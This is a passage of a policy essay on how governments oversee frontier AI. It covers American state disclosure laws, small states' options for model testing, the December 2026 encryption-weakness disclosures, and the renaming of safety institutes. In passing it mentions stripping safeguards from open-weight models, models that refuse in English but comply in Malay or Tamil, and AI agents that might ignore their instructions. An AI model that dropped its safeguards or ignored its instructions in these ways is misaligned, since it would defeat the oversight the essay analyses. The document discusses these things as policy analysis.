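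American states have also passed laws, which mainly require companies to disclose what they do. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is 0.005 per cent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

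The frameworks that these laws refer to began as voluntary promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates models, counted twelve companies that had published a framework. The frameworks usually name abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, that would require stronger precautions. A legal duty to publish a framework makes it harder for a company to drop its promises quietly, but the company still writes most of those promises itself.

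Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law of its kind. An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised in its framework. Because the auditors will be private, the state does not have to hire a hundred specialists, though it will need enough to recognise a poor audit. The arrangement resembles financial auditing, where a familiar weakness is that the company pays its auditor.

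None of these three state laws gives officials a routine right to test a model before release. At the federal level, President Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Under this requirement, the government still learns about many problems after they have happened.

California, New York and Illinois face almost no risk of invasion. Their legislators were responding to companies and products, as Congress had in 1938 and 1962. South Korea does face a threat from North Korea, but its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets a maximum fine of only 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The threat evidently did not persuade legislators to be strict with developers.

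### What small states can do

A small state acting alone has little chance of building an institute like Britain's. If ten countries split its £66 million annual budget equally, each would pay £6.6 million. The difficulty is trust, since a developer that hesitates to show an unreleased model to one foreign government will be much more reluctant to show it to ten.

Governments have so far shared testing methods more than models. In 2025 the international network ran a joint exercise on AI agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages, and Britain led those for cyberattacks. Testers also checked how well one model could judge another's behaviour, because nobody can read thousands of long records by hand. The organisers mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests and were not inspecting the developers.

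Singapore's role suggests a sensible division of labour. A tester in California may never notice that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Malay or Tamil. A small country with a few skilled people can find such a problem by testing a released model, then report it to the developer and to its own partners.

Testing tools are available for free, and several national institutes already use Inspect, the testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. In June 2026 the institute also released an Engineering Playbook for organisations "building their own AISI". The playbook could save a new body a year or two of work, but its staff would still need the judgement to decide whether a surprising result is real.

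Governments can test open-weight models without the developer's permission. Developers publish the numbers that make up these trained models, so any government with enough computers can run one privately and remove its safeguards. In 2026 the British institute found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It also tested a third, Kimi K3, with CAISI. A ministry in Tallinn or Taipei could study the same models to get a fair idea of what the best closed models could do half a year earlier.

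That is too late to prevent a release, but early enough to be useful to a hospital or power company. It would not show how well a closed model's safeguards work. Once a dangerous open-weight model is public, no government can recall it.

Partnerships can fill some of the remaining gap. Britain made agreements with Australia and Germany in May and June 2026, but neither is a small state, and an agreement to share research does not guarantee early access to models. The September dispute also showed the weakness of access that depends on another government. If Singapore relied on Britain's results and Britain needed US consent to test, a US refusal could leave both without results.

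In a 2026 dissertation, Ku treats this kind of dependence as permanent and defines digital sovereignty as the ability to keep governing while relying on foreign technology, rather than full control over it. A small state should therefore manage its dependence and avoid being forced to follow one great power, a strategy Ku calls hedging. Taiwan hedges mainly through its importance as a producer, which also limits its choices.

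Ku chose Taiwan, Singapore and Estonia as states that face a common pressure, so the comparison can show how their responses differ but not whether pressure made them capable. The framework is meant to describe the limits on what small states can do, and does not predict which will succeed. It still helps in thinking about access to frontier models, because each state has something different to offer.

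Estonia has the strongest formal position because, through the EU, it shares in powers that Britain lacks. An Estonian representative sits on the board that advises on enforcing the AI Act. Estonia is one of 27 member states, so its influence depends on whether its officials know more than those from the other states. It could send engineers to work in the AI Office, which needs them.

Singapore can offer testers and a neutral place to meet. Its institute already belongs to the network, and the country has good enough relations with both the United States and China to discuss testing methods with each.

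Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips on which frontier models run, which ought to give it more influence than either. But threatening to withhold chips would damage its own economy and anger the country it relies on for protection. It could more realistically ask for early access in return for continued cooperation, probably through Washington. Taiwan is also not part of the international network.

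All three can use their power as customers. In February 2025 Taiwan's premier banned public agencies from using the Chinese AI service DeepSeek, which required neither a testing institute nor a new law. A government that buys AI tools for its schools or offices can also make test results, notice of changes and the right to inspect conditions of the contract. Estonia began bringing AI tools into its secondary schools in 2025, so it has an opportunity to set such conditions.

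## Whether security pressure helps or hinders oversight of AI

Fear of other states has not led Israel, Taiwan or Estonia to build a leading institute for testing AI. But if a government already has some technical skill, security pressure can still change what its officials test and whom they tell about the results.

Security pressure may help oversight of AI, because security agencies bring money, urgency and staff cleared to see secret information. It may also hinder oversight, because a government that fears a rival may skip checks, exempt its own armed forces and hide bad results. A discovery that two AI companies disclosed in December 2026 supports both views.

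### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A bank's website, for example, proves its identity with a digital signature that nobody could forge without solving one of these problems. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics. Most organisations expected adoption to take years.

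Anthropic and OpenAI independently found weaknesses in some of the older mathematics while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when, according to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted on 5 December. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the dates of discovery, but said that the new standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat.

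The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and two other agencies had issued the first public warning three days earlier. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

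An ordinary regulator would have struggled to do all this, but the NSA employs mathematicians who can check an attack on a code without revealing it, and network operators take its warnings seriously. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move to the new standards in several years' time, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Britain's NCSC used the American warning to stress its existing deadlines, which its chief technology officer said were not optional.

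But the companies found the weaknesses in their own tests, and the government only heard about them. The episode is good evidence that security agencies can act on a warning, but much weaker evidence that they would have found the problem themselves.

### Countries that were not told

Britain shares intelligence with the United States through an arrangement that dates from the 1940s and also includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Estonia, Israel, Singapore and Taiwan are not members. They may have received private briefings, but nobody has said so publicly. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the head of Cloudflare, an American internet company, said the company had been briefed. An American company may therefore have known more that week than most governments.

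Those governments still received the most important advice, which was to adopt the new standards that anyone can use without permission. But they lacked the information to set priorities. Suppose a ministry has 100 computer systems, can convert 20 a year, and has 15 that use a weakened algorithm. If it knows which algorithm is weak, it can fix all 15 in nine months. If it has to choose at random, it will probably fix about three in the first year.

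Estonia has a particular reason to want the details because it moved its identity cards to elliptic-curve cryptography, one of the two main older methods, after the 2017 flaw in the cards. Soghoian describes how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. Estonia's cards use a 384-bit curve, so its officials would need to know whether the extra length protects them, and they should not have to work that out from a blog.

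European experts worry about depending on American intelligence for such information, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026), citing Politico. Belonging to the partnership does not fully solve the problem either. Britain's cyber agency received this secret only about two months after the White House asked companies to keep new models from Britain's AI testers.

### What secrecy costs

Many people confused the finding behind the warnings with a separate, theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the new standards. Anthropic had published that attack on 30 November, and outside cryptographers judged it to be no practical threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin fell sharply and that an American official told people they did not have to hoard food.

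Soghoian, a security specialist who plainly distrusts the NSA, argues that secrecy will lead organisations to rush their upgrades and break important systems. NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, said little and named no algorithms. As Soghoian understands it, the independent experts who know the details have had to promise not to discuss them. Soghoian wants cryptographers to be briefed and then allowed to speak publicly.

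The best argument for secrecy is that naming the algorithm would tell attackers where to look, which is a serious concern when anyone can rent a capable model to search for weaknesses. But two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a third laboratory could probably do the same, and secrecy may not delay attackers for long.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because an agency that reads foreign messages can benefit when a weakness stays in place. Nobody outside the agency can tell whether it already knew about these weaknesses. In December it urged everyone to change their encryption, which also helps protect the people it spies on. That is some evidence against the possibility that it knew and kept quiet to exploit them.

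Later restrictions on research are more worrying for oversight. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already stopped the companies' AI research on cryptography and had proposed conditions for any future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at the findings. Yet Anthropic describes this research as a way to learn what its models can do before releasing them. If the ban covers such tests, it has removed one of the checks that revealed the danger, even though it was meant to protect the country.

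### The argument that rules would help China

In Washington, the usual argument against stricter rules is that they would slow American companies while Chinese companies carried on. Congressman Babin makes a version of this argument when he describes AI as a race. It holds only if there is a rival and the checks take long enough to matter.

If Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind American ones at cyberattacks, as the British institute's tests suggested, a four-week test before each release would use up between 13 and 23 per cent of that lead. If every American model came out four weeks late, the gap would shrink by four weeks once and then stay the same. Developers could also keep working on the next model during the test. A short test is therefore hard to reject on these grounds, though a rule that tied up a company's best engineers for months could do real damage.

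The Trump administration's record is mixed. In September 2026 the heads of AI companies signed a voluntary framework for regulating themselves, according to Leong's *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (2026). President Trump then announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its mission seemed to be more about American dominance than regulation, according to *Trump Expands On Plans For New Superintelligence Force* (International Business Times, 2026). But the duty to report security incidents followed within days. The Straits Times saw this as a possible shift, because Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements.

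Security pressure can slow AI releases as well as speed them up. Fear of misuse had already led the administration to slow some releases. It asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although a White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. But a government can become strict about who may use a model while doing little to check whether it is safe for those users.

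### Exemptions for defence

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The official reason is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. The Act does not apply to software that an army commissions to find tanks in drone footage, but it does apply if the police later use the same software to find suspects. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to both banks and armies still has to meet the Act's requirements for that model, though a targeting tool that an army builds from it can be exempt.

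The EU AI Act exempts AI used for national security but does not define the term, which leaves room for abuse. Police who want to use live face recognition at a railway station must follow the Act's strict limits, but an intelligence service doing the same can argue that it is exempt. A government that finds the limits inconvenient therefore has a reason to give the job to the intelligence service.

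The exclusion is weak evidence that external threat weakens oversight, because it applies equally to Ireland and Estonia, and the division of powers behind it predates the current fear of Russia. Armies also remain under some control, since international law requires many states to review new weapons before using them. But these reviews depend on experts inside defence ministries, who may be hard to find.

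### Scarce experts in Estonia's defence ministry

Estonia's first strategy for military AI, published in March 2025, identified low AI expertise in defence institutions as a lasting problem, according to the RAND Europe study *Small State, Digital Giant* (Huismans, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The armed forces had also needed to fix basic gaps, such as air defence and ammunition production, before spending much on emerging technology. Some analysts also thought the military was sceptical of such technology.

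This is roughly what Besley and Persson's model of taxation would predict. A state that expects a danger in ten years has reason to train specialists, but if the danger could arrive next year, it has reason to buy artillery shells. This trade-off is harder for a small country because it has little money to lose on a failed project.

The evidence is thin, though. The source is a short case study, one of four that RAND Europe wrote for a project Microsoft commissioned, although RAND Europe kept editorial control. Its claims about urgent needs and military scepticism rest on a 2023 work by one analyst, Jermalavičius. The claim about scarce expertise comes from the defence ministry's strategy, and a ministry that wants money for AI has some reason to emphasise a shortage.

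Huismans and colleagues also report contrary evidence. Estonia plans to spend 30 to 50 per cent of its annual defence research budget on AI between 2026 and 2035. It set up a €100 million fund for the defence industry in January 2025, and its companies get quick feedback by testing equipment in Ukraine. The planned AI share applies only to research spending. If research were 1 per cent of the defence budget, AI would receive at most 0.5 per cent of the defence budget under this plan.

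Severe threat may have delayed military AI in Estonia and then sped it up. Neither effect is much evidence about oversight, because the new money is mainly for building and using AI. In TalTech's *AI at the gates* (2025), the Estonian cybersecurity professor Rain Ottis argues that AI for use in a crisis should first go through rigorous tests and exercises. Since the AI Act excludes purely military systems, Estonia cannot rely on the EU's AI Office to run those tests, and its own defence institutions have too few people who could do so.

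### From "safety" to "security" and "standards"

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. It also created a team to study criminal misuse of AI with the interior ministry.

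In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The American change therefore had less to do with fear of an enemy than the British one, although CAISI also gained the task of assessing foreign models.

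| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Gained** | Criminal misuse | Chinese models, including their political slant and possible back doors |
| **Kept** | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, safeguards, loss of human control | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| **Dropped or reduced** | Bias | Fairness and misinformation |

The British institute had done a small amount of work on bias. In early 2024, for example, it tested whether a model gave different careers advice to teenagers from richer and poorer families. After the change it continued to study some other social effects, including political persuasion. Wired reported in March 2025 that new instructions to the American institute's outside partners no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness and included a request to reduce "ideological bias".

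The American institute has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", though legal definitions stayed the same for the time being, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still say AI. By November the institute was appearing as CAISSI, with an extra S. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the institute asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, or how much a model improves what people can do. If 10 of 100 people complete a task without the model and 25 of another 100 complete it with the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

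Work on accidents also continues elsewhere in NIST. A May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants covered harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as cyberattacks, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The new names therefore don't reliably show what is tested. Tests for weapons and cyberattacks continued in both countries, while work on unfair treatment suffered.

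### Which risks get attention

A simple calculation helps explain that pattern. A government should delay a model for testing if the chance of finding a serious fault, multiplied by the harm that finding it would prevent, is greater than the loss from the delay. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 0.1, the harm is 30 and the loss is 2. The test's expected benefit is 3, so the government should run it. If the appearance of a hostile rival doubles the loss to 4, the test no longer justifies the delay.

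For cyberattacks, the rival also makes the fault more harmful, because someone is now waiting to exploit it. If the harm doubles to 60, the test is worth 6, and the government still runs it. But the rival doesn't increase the harm from a model that rejects qualified job applicants because of their race. That test is still worth 3, so a government that would have run it in safer times now skips it.

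The calculation overstates the conflict between the two tests. While a government is holding a model back to look for cyber dangers, officials can also test it for discrimination, which adds little or no time. But that testing needs staff and a mandate, and Britain removed much of the mandate.

Security pressure helps with the oversight of some accidents more than others. Security agencies care about a fault that could shut down a power grid, whether or not an enemy causes it. They have much less reason to care about a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, and it is unclear whether the American duty to report "security incidents" would cover such advice. Secrecy also does more harm here. Frances Kelsey learned that thalidomide damaged nerves from a letter in a medical journal, which she could not have read if the British government had classified it.

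Loss of human control is the hardest risk to judge. Security agencies know how to contain dangerous things and how to watch for insiders who turn against their employer, and both skills are useful with an AI agent that might ignore its instructions. The harm could also be so great that a test is worthwhile even if the chance of finding a fault is small. If the harm is 1,000 and the chance is 0.005, the test is worth 5, which is more than the higher loss from delay. If leaders think the chance is only 0.001, the test is worth 1 to them, and they will proceed without testing.

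The effect of a rival therefore depends heavily on how seriously leaders take the risk. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits. A president who agreed would have good reason to slow down even in a race, and to want China to slow down too, while one who thought the danger was science fiction would see only the disadvantages of waiting.
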